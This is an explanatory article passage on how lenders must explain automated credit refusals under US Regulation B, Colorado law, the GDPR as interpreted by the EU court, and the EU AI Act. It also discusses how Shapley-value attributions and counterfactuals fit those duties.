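If the model is always right, people who follow it 10 percentage points more often gain 10 points of accuracy. They gain six points if it is right 80% of the time, and lose four if it is right only 30% of the time. An informative explanation has to raise r by more than w, or lower w. A trial with only correct advice can't measure w, so it can't show whether an explanation is informative or only persuasive. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues included incorrect advice, and the benefit it found was too small to distinguish from zero.

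All these experiments tested explanations on people who were judging a case, or standing in for someone who would. A borrower who was refused a loan, by contrast, has no decision to make about the model. She wants to know why the bank turned her down, whether it made a mistake and what she can do about it.

### What must a US lender tell her?

In the United States, the bank has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell her its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons in writing or tell her she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* then gives her 60 days to ask and the bank 30 days to answer, so the reasons could arrive as late as 120 days after she applied. The 2.1 seconds KernelSHAP needed for the bank's 30 features would fit easily within these deadlines, as would the ten minutes it would take for the words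 in her file.

The notice has to state the principal reasons. It isn't enough to refer to the bank's internal policies or to say that she didn't reach the qualifying score. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

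The interpretation describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons for a scoring system. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. The average can be that of all applicants or that of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the bank uses a checklist with these points:

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 12 |
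| Average of all applicants | 20 | 18 |
| Average of applicants who barely passed | 14 | 21 |

A rejected credit applicant scores 10 points below the average for all applicants on income and 6 points below it on debt, so her notice lists income first. If the lender instead uses the average for applicants who barely passed, she is 4 points short on income and 9 on debt, so the notice lists debt first. Either notice would be lawful. When a model has 30 features and the notice has room for about four reasons, the choice of average can determine which reasons she sees.

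For a checklist, an applicant's shortfall against the average for all applicants is the interventional Shapley value with the sign removed, so interventional values are a natural way to extend the rule to more complex models. But in a model where the effect of income depends on debt, income has no separate score to compare with an average. The interpretation allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results, but it does not explain how a lender could show this for such a model.

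The accuracy requirement also rules out some explanations that researchers designed to be more meaningful. Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model doesn't use. If a model uses only spending, causal Shapley values can give half the credit to income. A notice that listed income would then name a factor the bank never scored. Causal SHAP can do the opposite and give zero credit to a factor the model did use.

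A lender must disclose a suppressor variable if it was a principal reason for the denial. If a model uses local prices to correct an applicant's spending, and she is denied a loan because of this correction, the bank must list local prices, even though they have nothing to do with repayment. The interpretation's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if its link to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain the link, and it can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short.

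According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the Bureau withdrew two circulars on these notices in May 2025, one of them specifically about complex algorithms. The rule and the official interpretation remain. In April 2026, the Bureau amended other parts of the same regulation. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

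Colorado's new law on automated decisions requires companies to give people further information within 30 days of an adverse outcome. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), people can also ask for the data behind the decision, have errors corrected and request a human review where commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

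### What must a European lender tell her?

European law requires more than a list of factors. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled the customer to meaningful information about the logic involved, but Dun & Bradstreet Austria did not provide it.

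According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which summarises the ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. The aim is to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

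The court suggests that one suitable form of explanation is to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The bank might tell the refused applicant in writing that it would have approved the loan if her recorded debt had been $8,000 lower. An attribution of −10 for debt doesn't contain this information, but the bank can get it by changing the debt figure and running the model again.

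A list of four factors might therefore satisfy the US rule and fall short of the European one. The court's suggestion isn't a fixed requirement, though, and it doesn't specify how many variations a company should report or which ones. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't set a general rule that excludes the right of access whenever a trade secret is involved.

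The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request for access, and up to two more if the request is complex, so it does not require instant answers either.

The EU's AI Act also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, classing them as high-risk. Once the Act's design requirements for such systems apply, Article 13 will require developers to make them transparent enough for a bank to interpret their output and use it properly. The bank's staff will do the interpreting, so the evidence from analysts and clinicians is relevant. An interface can make people feel they understand an output without helping them notice when it is wrong.

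Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by a decision, in this case the applicant, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, and the article sets no deadline for the explanation. Neither article requires the bank to tell applicants how to get a loan next time.

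### Which limit stands in the way?

Latency doesn't prevent a lender from meeting any of these duties, because it has 30 days and can run an exact or much more thorough calculation overnight. Speed matters to a content moderator or a fraud analyst who needs the explanation while the case is open, and Feedzai's fast explainers are meant for work like the analyst's. A lender that used them for its letters would accept errors for no legal benefit. Even for interventional values, they missed 16% of the three most important features on average. If each letter gave three reasons, that would be about one wrong reason for every two letters.

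A notice can be accurate even when the model relies on a misleading correlation. The bank discussed earlier has a model that favours people who apply at a branch, possibly only because its branches were closed during a recession. If the bank listed "place of application" as a principal reason, it would be describing the model correctly. The applicant might well find this reason odd and complain, which is one benefit of telling her. But the bank's duty to give reasons doesn't require it to find out why the correlation exists, and the applicant doesn't have the records to find out herself.

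The lack of causal information affects the applicant most directly, and the notice rules address it least. The US rule doesn't require the bank to say how a factor counted against her. The European court's suggestion concerns a change in her recorded data, so a truthful answer tells her what the model would have done with a different application. It doesn't tell her how her other entries would change if she paid off $8,000 of debt, perhaps by emptying her savings account. Algorithmic recourse is meant to answer that question, but it needs a causal model of her finances, and none of these rules requires a lender to have one.
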